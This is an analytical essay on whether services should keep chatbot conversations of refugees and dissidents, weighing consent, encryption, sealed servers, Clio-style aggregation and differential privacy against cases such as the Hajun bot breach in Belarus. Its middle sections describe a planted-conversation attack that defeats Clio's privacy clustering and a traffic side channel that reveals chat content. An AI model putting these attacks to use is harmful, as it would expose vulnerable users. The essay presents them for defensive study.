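If only people who feel safe leave records, developers will build chatbots around their needs. Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2025) make this point about mental health in *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns*, drawing on earlier research. Usable data often comes from people willing to volunteer sensitive information, so models can work well for the majority and overlook people who are marginalised or guarded about their privacy.

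The same reasoning applies strongly to at-risk users, because their questions are unusual and mistakes can harm them more. Most people who need to replace a passport can safely contact their embassy, but for a dissident this could be disastrous because it reveals his location to the government. A developer who had never seen a dissident's question might not think to test whether the chatbot gives this advice. On this view, excluding refugees' chats to protect them also leaves them with worse answers than other users get.

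That is a good reason to include their situations in tests, but a weaker reason to keep their conversations. Asylum lawyers and former refugees know about the embassy problem, and an agency can pay them to write test questions. They will miss some problems, because people who have been through the process several times forget what confused them at first and may not know about a border rule that changed last week. An agency could use their questions to test for known dangers and a small sample of real chats to find others.

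Keeping records can also distort them. About half of the people Kwesi and colleagues interviewed withheld or disguised details when they used chatbots for mental health. One woman asked for a story about a 65-year-old character in a book, then discussed her own problems through the character. If a refugee knows the agency stores her words, she may leave out the smuggler, the beating or the ethnic group that explains why she fled, and the log will lack the details developers could have learned from.

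Keeping the archive is also unfair because the people in it suffer if it leaks, while much of the benefit goes to later users. Some people would accept this willingly. Five of the 21 interviewees said they shared freely because they hoped to help others. One said, "I don't want other people to go through everything that I've gone through." She was in the United States and using Replika, a commercial companion app. A person hiding from a government might feel the same way, but someone would have to ask her to find out.

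### Crisis Text Line and Loris

Crisis Text Line, a US charity whose volunteers answer text messages from people in distress, studied its old conversations to work out whom to answer first. It found that texts mentioning ibuprofen led to emergency calls far more often than texts containing the word "suicide". This would have been hard to guess without the records. With this kind of analysis, the charity can move a person who has taken an overdose to the front of the queue.

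In 2018 the charity Crisis Text Line launched a company called Loris, which sold software to help customer-service staff handle difficult conversations. The charity removed names and other identifying details from its conversation data and gave the data to Loris to build the software. The charity owned part of Loris and stood to receive some of its revenue, and for a time one person ran both organisations.

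Politico, a US news outlet, reported the arrangement on 28 January 2022. Crisis Text Line said its users had consented. People who texted for help received a link to terms of service, about 50 paragraphs long, that disclosed the sharing, and the charity treated anyone who kept texting as having agreed. Critics doubted that someone in a suicidal crisis would read the terms first. Three days after the report, the charity stopped sharing data and asked Loris to delete what it held. The charity also said Loris had not accessed the data since early 2020. Danah Boyd, a technology researcher on the charity's board, wrote that she had been wrong to support the arrangement.

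People were angry about what Loris used the messages for, though no one showed that it had identified a texter. Someone who texts about killing himself might be glad for the charity to use his words to help the next person, but not want a company to use them to sell software. The charity's consent process did not let him agree to the first use and refuse the second.

### What users have agreed to

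AI companies also rely heavily on terms and settings. According to Anthropic's privacy policy, as reproduced on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, Anthropic may train its models on users' chats unless they opt out. Even if they do, it may use a chat to improve its models if its systems flag the chat for safety review or the user reports it. This exception probably affects at-risk users more than most, because people who write about torture, abuse or suicide are more likely to trigger a flag.

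Consent means little if people misunderstand what they are accepting, and interviews by Kwesi and colleagues suggest that many do. In August and September 2024, the team spoke to 21 US adults who used general-purpose chatbots for mental health support at least once a month. The team left the word "privacy" out of its recruitment materials to avoid attracting people who already worried about it. Thirteen participants said a main concern was unwanted sharing of their chat logs, for example with employers or insurers. Thirteen said they never read privacy policies, and 17 had only a vague idea of how companies stored or used their data. Seven wrongly assumed that HIPAA, the US medical privacy law, or similar rules protected what they wrote.

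We can't infer from those numbers how common such beliefs are among users in general. The researchers recruited everyone through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, so the group probably leaned young and comfortable with technology. They also collected no usage logs, so they relied on what people remembered and chose to admit. Researchers who want records kept can fairly point out that logs would have let the team compare what people said about their privacy habits with what they typed.

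Warning people when they are about to share personal details may work better than a policy. Nezhad and colleagues had ten computer science students complete tasks such as drafting emails and summarising documents in a simulated version of ChatGPT. In the second of two sessions, a panel appeared when a student tried to send personal details. It highlighted names, addresses and similar items and offered to remove them, generalise them or replace them with fake ones. The students concentrated on the task and showed limited concern for privacy without the panel, but protected more information when it appeared, sometimes including details it had not highlighted.

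The students handled data the researchers had supplied, so a leak would not have harmed them. Because everyone used the plain version first, practice may explain part of the change. In any case, the panel would be of limited use to Mariam. It could catch her brother's name, but it ignored health details by design, and looking for names and addresses would miss the fact that he writes for a banned newspaper.

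People may also agree to the terms long before they have anything sensitive to say. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026) studied US adults who used chatbots for emotional support at least weekly. The researchers interviewed 18 people, and smaller groups kept diaries for four weeks, joined focus groups or gave a final interview. Most participants had started with work, study or planning and drifted into personal matters. One said, "I don't think I actually realized it was happening". Someone who agrees to the terms to get help with a spreadsheet has hardly considered what will happen to the conversation she has a year later about her marriage.

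Many of these participants knew about the privacy risks but carried on because they couldn't afford therapy or had nobody else to talk to. One had stopped therapy over the cost, and another could not pay $200. Lacking alternatives weakens consent even when people understand the terms. Consent is weaker still for a refugee whose only source of legal information is the agency's bot, because refusing the terms could mean going without advice.

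In *Towards Trustworthy AI*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2025) analysed 4,438 Reddit posts and 48,797 comments about seven chatbots. Users mentioned privacy less often than unreliable answers, and tended to discuss it as something they traded for usefulness. But people with the most to fear from exposure are unlikely to explain their reasons on a public forum.

None of these four studies focused on refugees or dissidents. Vecchione and colleagues included people who had moved to the United States from abroad, but asked them about emotional support. The dangers that participants in the interview studies described were mostly lost jobs, higher insurance costs and embarrassment. The closest evidence on refugees concerns registration data, including data that aid workers collected from Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh. Some of those refugees said nobody had asked for their consent to share their data.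 All three studies that worked with participants directly recruited people who already used chatbots, so their samples left out anyone who avoided chatbots out of fear.

An agency could answer Mariam's question first and then ask about reuse in her own language, with separate choices for checking errors, training models and sharing with other organisations. That would be better than a link to its terms. It could also promise that refusing would not affect her help or her asylum claim, and show her the exact text it wanted to keep. Fewer people would agree, and those who did would probably be the least frightened, so the agency would still need its lawyers and former refugees to write the missing cases. Mariam can also agree only to share what happened to her, and can't consent on behalf of her brother, her uncle or the driver.

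## The case for technical protection instead of deletion

Deleting Mariam's chat keeps it from a court, but it also hides the wrong answer about her passport. Some engineers and companies think an operator can avoid this choice by keeping the record, or the lesson from it, in a form that neither the operator's staff nor a judge can read. Ordinary encryption doesn't do this, because a court can order whoever has the key to decrypt the record.

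### Running the model on the phone

The simplest design runs the model on the user's own device. She downloads an app that contains a small language model, and her phone generates the answers. The app can then work without a connection, and the agency receives nothing it could lose or hand over. She still has to trust the phone's operating system and also the app's developer, because the app could send her text elsewhere.

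A model with 4 billion parameters (the numbers it learned in training) takes up 2 gigabytes, half the memory of a 4-gigabyte phone, even if the app stores each parameter in only 4 bits. Such a model is also likely to make more mistakes than the much larger ones behind commercial chatbots. If an asylum rule changes, the app will give the old answer until the user downloads an update. Mariam would also need a separate app, since an agency can't put its own model inside WhatsApp, and the app's icon could expose her at a checkpoint.

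Mireshghallah and Li recommend minimising data on the device before sending it, and using hybrid designs, which split the work between a phone and a server. A small model on Mariam's phone could reduce her message to "Can someone apply for asylum here without a passport?" and send only that sentence to a larger model, so the details about her brother, the driver and the river would stay on the phone.

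This works only if the small model leaves out the right details. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) instructed several models to leave personally identifying information out of their summaries of 100 invented medical chats. Of the two models with 4 billion parameters, one included the person's illness in 39% of its summaries and the other in 73%. The instructions listed names, locations and contact details but not illnesses, so better instructions might help. But no list would cover everything an asylum seeker might reveal.

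A soldier who makes Mariam unlock her phone can read everything the app has saved. The app could erase each chat when she closes it, but then she would lose her history, as she would under a deletion policy.

### A history only the user can open

A second design keeps the history on a server, encrypted with a key that stays with the user. Her phone creates the key and encrypts each finished conversation before uploading it. The server returns the encrypted text when she signs in on a device that has the key. A court order to the operator would produce the encrypted text and its metadata, such as the account and the time of each upload. A survivor who came back after a month could show an adviser what she had said last time, and the helpline would have no readable copy.

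Refugees often lose phones, and if the only decryption key was on the phone, the chat history is lost too. The agency could keep a spare key, but a court could demand it. A recovery code on paper avoids that problem, but the user then has to hide the paper.

The key does not protect Mariam from her husband if he knows her passcode, and the longer she has used the service, the more he can read.

The key also protects only the stored text. A model needs readable text to answer a question, so a server has a readable copy for at least a few seconds. An operator could copy the message during that time, willingly or under orders.

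### Sealed servers

Confidential computing is meant to close that gap. The model runs in a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a computer whose memory the rest of the machine cannot read. The company that owns the server can shut the environment down but, if the hardware works, cannot read the data inside it.

Biderman, Narayan and Ré (2025), in *Mind the Trust Gap*, describe the steps of such a chat. The user's device and the sealed environment agree on a temporary secret key. The environment then proves that it is a genuine Nvidia H100 AI chip running in confidential mode, a step called attestation. The two sides exchange encrypted, signed messages, each carrying a number that works only once, so that nobody can reuse a recorded message.

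Attestation can cover the software as well as the chip. The hardware computes a fingerprint of the program it has loaded, and the user's device compares it with the fingerprint of the version outsiders have inspected. If an engineer adds a line that saves every chat, the fingerprints no longer match.

Several companies have built such systems. Meta described its own in *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) and a year later used it for Incognito Chat, a mode for talking to Meta's AI. According to Meta's *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* (2026), the company cannot see these conversations, which disappear by default. The Next Web's *Meta launches Incognito Chat on WhatsApp* adds that the server saves no history. By contrast, Mireshghallah and Li found that ChatGPT's "Temporary Chat" kept conversations for up to 30 days for safety purposes.

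Google's version, Private AI Compute, supports features on its Pixel 10 phones and uses sealed hardware from the chipmaker AMD, according to InfoQ (2025). Moxie Marlinspike, who created the encrypted messenger Signal, has built a chatbot called Confer on the same principle. Confer's software is open source, and users can verify which code the service is running, according to Goodin (2026).

None of these services would have protected Mariam's message to the agency. Incognito Chat covers conversations with Meta's own AI, but a message to an organisation still passes through a gateway that decrypts it. To protect messages like hers, the agency would have to run a model on sealed hardware and persuade people to use its own app or website instead of WhatsApp.

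A sealed system can also have flaws. The security firm Trail of Bits audited WhatsApp's system before launch and found several that compromised its privacy protections, all of which Meta has since fixed. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) warns that "every unmeasured input and missing validation can become a vulnerability". An unmeasured input is anything the program loads that the fingerprint doesn't cover. For example, if the fingerprint doesn't cover a settings file, someone could use that file to change how the program behaves while the proof still looks correct. The audit is a reason to trust Meta's system more, but its findings also justify being wary of similar systems that nobody has audited.

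A government might order the company to change the code. In 2016 a US judge ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI get into a locked iPhone. Apple refused, and the FBI dropped the case after getting in another way, so the courts never settled whether Apple could be forced to comply. Attestation makes it hard to carry out such an order secretly, because the altered program would have a new fingerprint. The altered program also couldn't recover chats that the server never saved, so it would expose only later conversations.

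One weakness in that reply is that the company that runs the server usually also writes the app that checks the fingerprint, so one order could cover both. Open code helps, but few refugees will compare fingerprints themselves, so they depend on strangers who do and who live where the government can't silence them. In August 2026, three months after Incognito Chat appeared, TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* (2026) still listed open questions about verifying it.

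### What the network can still see

Even a perfectly sealed message has to cross a network, where encryption hides its words but not the size and timing of each data packet. Many chatbots send a reply in small pieces as the model produces it, which gives an observer a long series of sizes and times.

*Beyond Data Privacy* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) surveys attacks that infer a chat's content from the size and timing of its network traffic. An observer without access to the phone or the server can use packet sizes to estimate the length of each token (a word or part of a word). Because language is predictable, those lengths can be enough to reconstruct some of the text. Response times can also reveal the topic, because some techniques that speed up a model work better on predictable text.

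A method like this could be dangerous even if it made many mistakes. Suppose a mobile network in a border province carries 100,000 chatbot conversations a day, and ten are about asylum. An observer who catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the rest gets a list of about 109 conversations, about 100 of them mistakes. A careful prosecutor would find the list nearly useless, but police willing to question 100 wrongly flagged people could question everyone on it in a week.

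Providers can obscure the pattern by padding every packet to the same size. If the average piece of text has five characters and the provider pads each one to 30, the text takes six times as much data, which matters to people who pay by the megabyte. Sending the reply in larger batches uses less data but makes the user wait. If an agency's bot sends each answer as a single WhatsApp message, an observer sees only one length per answer, and the agency could pad its standard answers to the same length.

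According to InfoQ, requests to Google's Private AI Compute pass through relays run by other companies, so that Google can't connect a question to the user's IP address. Mariam's mobile network would still see her phone connect to the relay.

### Keeping the lesson and deleting the chat

To find out where its bot goes wrong, an agency may not need to keep anyone's words. In 2024 Anthropic introduced Clio, a system for studying how people use Claude without having staff read their conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, explain how it works:

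1. A model summarises each conversation and leaves out private details.
2. Software turns each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups summaries with similar numbers into clusters.
3. Clio discards any cluster that has too few conversations or comes from too few accounts.
4. A model writes a title and description for each remaining cluster.
5. Another model checks the descriptions and removes any cluster that still reveals private information.

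Mariam's chat might end up as one of 300 behind the line "Ask how to apply for asylum without identity documents".

In a test on 5,000 real conversations, the checking model found private information in about 10% of the originals, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the cluster descriptions. Clio sorted 19,476 invented chats into the right broad topics 94% of the time. Its accuracy was above 92% in all 15 languages tested, which included Arabic and Armenian but not Tigrinya or Rohingya.

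Clio hides individual chats from people who read its reports but not from a court, because it works on conversations that Anthropic has stored. An agency could get more protection by running the analysis every night, keeping the report and deleting the chats. A court could then obtain only one day's messages and the accumulated statistics.

In 2026 Anthropic opened the system, now called Anthropic Insights, to three outside research groups. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) says each group studied about 250,000 conversations but received only aggregates. Anthropic also gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits to try to identify users from the results. The specialists identified nobody, according to the *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026).

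Annamalai and colleagues think the audit assumed too weak an adversary. They built their own copy of Clio and simulated an attacker who knows a person's age, gender and at least one symptom and wants to learn their illness. The attacker plants conversations so that Clio puts the target's chat in the same cluster. With the most vulnerable model, the attack revealed the illness in 65% of the invented medical chats, and it was almost always right when it named one. In a separate test, the checking model that should remove leaking clusters missed all 163 it was given.

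The attack worked less often on larger collections. When the copy ran on Claude models and the attacker knew five symptoms, the attack worked on 26% of the targets among 1,000 chats, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. Anthropic argues that the attack is impractical against its own service, because an attacker would not know a study's question or dates in advance, and the planted chats would have to be randomly sampled from a huge volume of traffic.

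That answer is fairly good for Claude but poor for an agency with 400 Tigrinya chats a year, because the agency would probably analyse all of them and anybody can message its free bot. Anthropic plans to protect people better by raising the minimum number of users in a cluster. If the agency did the same, it might have too few Tigrinya speakers for them to appear in the report.

### Differential privacy

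Clio's protection depends on how well its models follow instructions. Differential privacy replaces this with a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can affect what the operator publishes. The operator adds random noise to the results, and the limit holds whatever else the adversary knows. The formal condition is:

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

M is the randomised procedure that turns chats into a report. D and D′ are two collections of chats that are identical except that one contains an extra chat, such as Mariam's. S is any set of possible reports, and the condition must hold whether the extra chat is in D or D′. A smaller ε (epsilon) gives more privacy. δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases where the main limit fails, often one in 100,000 or less.

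When δ = 0 and ε = 1, adding or removing Mariam's chat can multiply the probability of any result by at most e, or about 2.72. When ε = 0.1, the limit is about 1.11. Suppose that without her chat, the report would have a 10% chance of mentioning confiscated passports. Including her chat could raise that to about 27% when ε = 1, but only to about 11% when ε = 0.1. In the second case, someone who sees the mention learns almost nothing about whether she wrote.

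The noise makes small numbers unreliable. In a simple count, where each chat adds at most one, the typical error is about 1 when ε = 1 and about 10 when ε = 0.1. The bot run by the agency in the previous section gave dangerous answers in 2% of both its 50,000 Arabic chats and its 400 Tigrinya chats. An error of 10 hardly matters to the Arabic count of 1,000, but it is larger than the Tigrinya count of eight, so the noise hides dangerous answers in the language where they are already harder to find.

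*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) presents a system like Clio with differential privacy. The system groups chats using a noisy method and drops groups that appear too small. For each sampled chat, a model picks up to five keywords from a fixed list, and the system adds noise to the keyword counts. Another model then writes each group's description from the most frequent keywords, without seeing any chats.

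The researchers measured how many of the topics found by an ordinary, Clio-like system also appeared in Urania's results. The score was 0.907 with no privacy noise, 0.723 at the loosest private setting and 0.078 at the strictest. Between those two private settings, the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300. Even at the strictest setting, the separate values of ε add up to 5, which allows a factor of about 148. That is a worst case, and the real leak may be far smaller, but an agency would lose most of the topics in exchange for a formal guarantee that still looks weak.

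Even loose privacy settings made the planted-chat attack less reliable. When Annamalai and colleagues tried it on Urania with Claude models and ε = 25, the attacker's confident guesses were right 48% of the time, compared with 100% against Clio.

Urania's guarantee covers one conversation, so it weakens for people who write often. With δ = 0, the limits for each chat multiply, so at ε = 0.1 a woman with 20 chats has a limit of e², or 7.39, instead of 1.11. To address this, *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (Razeghi, 2026) caps each user's total contribution before adding noise. Its system measures topics from a list that the operator fixes in advance, so an agency could follow "passport missing or confiscated" from month to month but wouldn't discover a problem that nobody had put on the list.

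Both methods still need someone to hold the original chats while the analysis runs. Google has tried to avoid this by running the analysis on sealed servers. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which the user's device encrypts the data and limits which processing steps a server may apply to it. According to Google Research's *Toward provably private insights into AI use*, a language model analyses the data on the sealed servers, differential privacy protects the results, and outsiders can inspect the server's code. Of all these designs, this comes closest to letting an agency learn from its chats without holding a copy that it could read or surrender. The sealed servers may still have security holes, and the problem with small groups remains.

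### Emergencies and small budgets

How well each design protects Mariam depends on who is trying to get her chats. The table covers the case in which the agency deletes the originals after extracting the aggregates.

| Who wants the chats | Model on her phone | History under her key | Sealed server | Aggregates only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husband who can unlock her phone | Everything the app saved | The whole history | Whatever the app still displays | Any copy on her phone |
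| State with an order to the agency | Nothing | Scrambled history and metadata; new messages if it can make the agency copy them | Metadata; new messages if it can force a change of code | Chats not yet deleted, then only the report |
| Thief who copies the agency's servers | Nothing | Scrambled history and metadata | Metadata, unless the seal has a flaw | Chats not yet deleted, then only the report |
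| Mobile network | The app download | Times and sizes of messages | Times and sizes of messages | Times and sizes of messages |

Aggregate data can't identify one person in danger. If a woman writes that her husband will kill her tonight and no other chats are similar, the system discards her chat because the cluster is too small. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio can't identify rare but serious cases. For safety work, Anthropic therefore turns off the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check, and lets a few authorised staff link the results to individual accounts.

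Supporters of technical protection can reply that help has to come during the chat. A classifier on the phone or inside the sealed server could detect a threat, show the user a shelter's number and offer a call from a caseworker. Readable messages would leave the phone or server only if she agreed. This would work for many people, but not for someone too frightened to accept. Some other tasks, such as appealing a ban, also need an individual record.

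Cost is another obstacle, though little of it comes from the analysis itself. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that Clio could process 100,000 conversations for $48.81 at 2024 prices, so the agency's 50,000 Arabic chats would have cost about $24. The main expense is hiring people who can set up sealed hardware, choose a sensible ε and respond when an auditor finds a flaw. Ready-made services also cost money. In *Confer*, a thread on the Privacy Guides forum, users quoted a price of about $34 for full access, with a free tier limited to 20 messages a day. One also complained that signing in required a Google account, which is a poor fit for someone trying not to leave a trace.

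Small charities could share one sealed service and split the cost of engineers and audits. But they would all depend on the same operator, so a government that blocked the service or forced a change in its code would affect every charity's users at once.

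## Have private conversations been used against the people who had them?

Several states and at least one blackmailer have used private conversations against the people who had them. These cases bear on whether it is worth protecting chat records, which takes money and skill, or deleting them, which can hurt users. The largest well-documented case began with a chatbot in Belarus, where President Alexander Lukashenko's government has jailed many opponents since the mass protests of 2020.

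### Belaruski Hajun

Belaruski Hajun was a volunteer project that tracked Russian and Belarusian troops. The activist Anton Matolka founded it in early 2022, shortly before Russia invaded Ukraine. Anyone in Belarus who saw a column of tanks could send a photo to the project's bot on the messaging app Telegram. The bot passed messages to administrators, who sometimes wrote back with questions. According to Kikot (2025), in *Rights group*, the project had about 1,500 active contributors a day in February and March 2022.

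The security services got into Hajun's bot through an old invitation link. According to *Polina Zyl sentenced*, from the Belarusian news outlet Nasha Niva, someone sent the link, apparently in 2022, to Zyl, who was probably the only administrator inside Belarus. It never expired, and nobody seems to have remembered it. When police detained Zyl in February 2025, they were interested in the 2020 protests and did not know about her work for Hajun. Then they got into her phone, found the link and used it to download the bot's messages, along with the senders' usernames and account IDs.

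Pro-government channels later published what they presented as her correspondence with Matolka. In it, he writes that giving someone in Belarus access to the bot is "a violation of all possible rules", and she assures him that she will get away. The channels had reason to pick the most embarrassing lines, but Matolka admitted that the security failure was his.

Two design faults made the link much more damaging, according to Militarnyi's *Belarus Arrests Citizen After Telegram Bot Breach Exposes Informants*, which cites an opposition Telegram channel. Anyone who joined could read messages from years earlier. The bot also kept each sender's Telegram ID, which stays the same when people change their account settings, so police who had already linked an ID to a person would recognise that contributor even under a false name.

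When Matolka warned contributors on 5 February 2025, channels close to the security services were already posting screenshots, and he did not know how much the intruders had copied, according to Pozirk's *Biełaruski Hajun reports data breach*. Two days later, news came that a 42-year-old worker at the Mozyr oil refinery had become the first person arrested, and Hajun closed. Nasha Niva writes that the security services' channels had demanded the closure and promised lighter punishment for detained contributors in return. The archive therefore gave the state leverage over the operator as well as the contributors.

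Police had caught a few contributors before the breach. Matolka knew of ten arrests by September 2023, according to the encyclopedia article *Belarusian Hajun project*. Police had identified some of these people from street cameras and others by finding the bot on their phones. Once they had the archive, they could work through a list of senders.

### Deleted on the phone, kept by the bot

Kiryl, a 31-year-old water utility worker, was on the road from Minsk to his home town when he saw several kilometres of military vehicles. He sent photos to the Hajun bot, and did the same when he saw more equipment about a day later. Including his answers to the administrators' questions, he sent 37 messages. The person replying through the bot reminded him to clear the conversation from his phone, which he did. In Nasha Niva's *What is the court's logic in the Hayun case?*, he recalls that it took less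 than five minutes and that he then forgot about it.

Kiryl read about the breach in early 2025 and deleted one of his Telegram accounts just in case. Officers came for him on 6 May. They found no trace of the bot on his phone, and experts who examined his old comments found nothing criminal in them. He thought there was no case against him until he learned that investigators had the bot's copy of the whole conversation.

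In October 2025 a court sentenced Kiryl to four years in a penal settlement. The authorities treat all messages sent within 24 hours as one episode, so the photos he sent over two days counted as a repeat offence. He knew of defendants with seven or eight episodes who were allowed to serve their sentences at home. An investigator told him he could leave on bail of €10,000, but another stopped the release after he had started signing the papers. The man in the next office, who had sent more messages, went home. Kiryl's wife has multiple sclerosis and depends on his help, but the Supreme Court rejected their appeal, and he fled the country.

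Andrei Yegorov, a Ukrainian living in the Belarusian town of Yelsk, sent about 20 messages to a channel over a week in 2022. He deleted them when the authorities declared the channel extremist. More than three years later, a caller told him that his car had been in a fatal accident. He went outside to look, and men in civilian clothes seized him. Investigators then showed him his own photos, some with his dashboard in the frame. Euroradio's *Suffered for supporting Ukraine* (2026) changed some details of his story to protect him, so it is weaker evidence than Kiryl's on any particular point. In both accounts, though, deleting the messages did not protect the man who sent them.

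Clearing the phone was still good advice, because officers did search phones for the bot. But neither man could delete the most important copy, and both believed the danger had passed. Someone who knew about that copy might have left Belarus when the breach became public.

### Paying to be forgotten

Since the summer of 2025, Belarusian officials have used the Hajun messages to obtain money, a practice the rights group Viasna describes in Reform.news' *Some Defendants in ‘Hajun Case’ Offered Chance to Avoid Prosecution Through Payments*. One man had sent the Hajun bot a single message. According to a source familiar with his case, he was told to transfer several thousand dollars to a state centre for emergency medicine, with only a verbal agreement that the authorities would then forget about him. He paid, received no documents and stayed free.

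Others paid after the case had started. Prisoners wrote home asking their relatives to do "charity work", and later passed the request through lawyers. One family gave money to a medical institution and a welfare organisation, and the defendant received a sentence he could serve at home. He said officers had not openly asked for the money and he had heard about the practice from other detainees. He also knew of people who had paid and gone to prison anyway.

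The EU's asylum agency, EUAA, describes a more official arrangement for people who had donated money to support Ukraine. A prosecutor declines to open a case because the person has disclosed the offence and compensated for the damage. The Hajun payments may sometimes work this way, but the man with one message had no document to show if another investigator opened his file.

*From Streets to Screens* (2025), a report by the Belarusian rights groups Dissidentby and Human Constanta, describes an older practice in which the KGB, Belarus's security service, summoned people who had given money to banned groups and pressed them to confess and pay about ten times the donation. Some who paid still ended up in court for the same donation.

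### Counting the defendants

By 3 December 2026, Viasna had confirmed 242 defendants in the Hajun case, and courts had convicted at least 237 people, according to a Viasna post relayed in Charter 97's *В Беларуси продолжают судить по «делу Гаюна»* (2026). Most defendants received restricted freedom at home, which Belarusians call "home chemistry", but some went to prison.

The true number is certainly higher, because Viasna counts only people whose cases it can confirm. Anastasia Vasilchuk of Viasna told Kikot that the group lost access to Belarus's public court database in spring 2025, and that propaganda channels had stopped posting about arrests. In October 2025, Viasna had confirmed 88 defendants nationwide, while Charter 97's *The "Gayoon" Trials Are Going On Almost Every Day* (2025) reported more than 250 detentions in the Homel region alone.

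The government's own records also suggest a larger number. Between January and September 2026, the Interior Ministry added 526 people convicted of "facilitating extremist activities" to a public list, and the overwhelming majority were Hajun defendants, according to Reform.news' *Viasna Has Information On 234 Confirmed Convictions In The “Hajun Case”*. If four in five were, that is about 420 people, not counting anyone added in 2025. The Kyiv Independent reported that the list included Hajun defendants whom rights groups had never heard of.

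24 Канал's *Понад 400 засуджених* (2026), from a Ukrainian news site, gives 222 convictions in October 2026. This is fewer than Viasna's Hajun total a month earlier because it comes from a separate Viasna tally, which covers people punished for supporting Ukraine and sorts them by what they did.

| Date | Figure | What it counts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 88 | Hajun defendants Viasna had confirmed | Kikot |
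| December 2025 | 122 | People Viasna knew to have been detained and convicted | Dissidentby and Human Constanta |
| February 2026 | 183 | People detained or convicted | EUAA |
| September 2026 | 234 | Confirmed convictions | Reform.news |
| October 2026 | 222 | Convictions for sharing images of Russian equipment, within a total of 419 for supporting Ukraine | 24 Канал |
| December 2026 | 242 | Confirmed defendants, with at least 237 convictions | Charter 97 |

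The breach is beyond serious doubt, since Matolka admitted it and the security services boasted about it. Most of the individual stories come from one person each, but they agree on how investigators got the messages.

### When making contact is the crime

Belarusian prosecutors often need very little evidence of what a person wrote. Dissidentby and Human Constanta quote a Hajun judgment in which the court described the offence as having "contacted the Telegram bot" by 10 February 2023 with intent to assist extremist activity. The court treated the defendant's disagreement with Russia's invasion as part of that intent.

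Another bot, Peramoha ("Victory"), let people leave contact details and say whether they would join future protests. Police detained at least 39 people for registering, although most users had only pressed "start". At least 29 more people faced detention for trying to join the Kastus Kalinouski Regiment, a Belarusian unit in Ukraine's army, or registering with its chatbot. A court convicted one of these men after finding that he had tried to register, packed his belongings and tried to cross the border into Ukraine. Dissidentby and Human Constanta quote this judgment but present him as convicted simply for trying to register.

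Some of the records were false because officers had opened Peramoha and similar bots on seized phones, making it look as if the owners had used them. A bot's log could help an owner, since it might show that the first contact came an hour after the arrest. That would be a good reason to keep timestamps in a country with independent judges, but in Belarus the defendant would have to ask a banned organisation for the log and then persuade a court to believe it.

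The security services also built copies of real activists' bots, including their design, and collected whatever people typed. In December 2022 they posed as Hajun and asked the project's subscribers for their full names, birth dates and addresses. They receive every message sent to a fake bot directly, so the real operator's encryption and retention policy can't protect the people who use it.

Officers have even started the conversations themselves. After Russia invaded Ukraine, they or their helpers went on chat roulette, a type of site that pairs strangers for video chats, and steered the conversation towards the war. They recorded the answers, then identified the speakers from social media profiles and details in the background. Dissidentby knows of at least 12 such cases, but does not know what happened to ten of the people. Dzmitry Lahutsenka was sentenced to three years in prison and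 was released under a pardon after a year and a half.

Small group chats have also been used against their members. From October 2020 to May 2021, an undercover police officer worked inside the Black Book of Belarus, a project that published personal data about officials and security officers, and could read the team's messages as they arrived. Courts convicted at least 37 people in that case, but many of them had supplied other people's private details, so it is a less clear example than Hajun of people being punished for private conversations. Courts have also convicted at least 50 people over neighbourhood chats, according to Nasha Niva's *At least 50 people convicted in the “yard chats case”*.

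Russia prosecutes similar contact as treason, which has carried a possible life sentence since 2023. Russian courts have convicted people who wrote to Telegram bots they believed belonged to the Freedom of Russia Legion, a unit of Russians fighting for Ukraine. Russian lawyers and journalists have reported that the security service, the FSB, ran some of these bots. These cases are harder to check than the Belarusian ones because courts hear treason cases behind closed doors, so outsiders often have only a short FSB statement and whatever the defence lawyer is allowed to repeat.

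### Kevin Euceda's therapy notes

Hajun contributors knew they were helping the opponents of a government that jails people for lesser acts. Kevin Euceda, whose story Hannah Dreier told in the Washington Post in February 2020, thought he was talking to someone who was there to help him.

Euceda came to the United States from Honduras alone at 17 and asked for asylum. The government placed him in a shelter for migrant children and required him to see a therapist, who told him that their conversations were confidential. He told her that MS-13 had taken over his home after his grandmother died and made him work for the gang, and that he fled when it later ordered him to kill someone.

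The therapist wrote a report, as shelter rules required when a child disclosed gang involvement. The report went to the Office of Refugee Resettlement, the part of the US health department that runs the shelters. That office moved him to a more secure facility and passed the information to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), whose lawyers used it in immigration court to argue against him. He was still in detention when Dreier's article appeared, more than two years after he had arrived.

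Each transfer followed the agencies' own rules, and no hacking was involved. A frightened boy explained that a gang had forced him to work for it, but the summary that reached the court made him look like a gang member. A lawyer who wants to deport someone can quote the damaging line and leave out the rest.

Euceda's case is well documented because he let Dreier report it and she could read the documents. It does not show how many other children's notes were passed on in the same way, since most of those children had no reporter covering their cases and many had no lawyer.

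Professional bodies for psychologists condemned the practice, and members of Congress introduced bills to keep therapy notes out of immigration proceedings. In March 2021 the health and homeland security departments ended a 2018 agreement under which they had shared information about migrant children and the adults who offered to take them in. In 2024 the health department went further and adopted a regulation that banned giving those adults' immigration status to enforcement agencies. It removed the ban in March 2025, under a new administration. The reversal did not concern therapy notes, but a child who confided in a counsellor in 2024 would have been relying on the same department to keep its rules.

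### Vastaamo

Vastaamo ran psychotherapy clinics across Finland and kept therapists' notes in a poorly protected database that could be reached from the internet. A hacker copied the records of about 33,000 patients, which included accounts of affairs, abuse and suicidal thoughts alongside names and national identity numbers.

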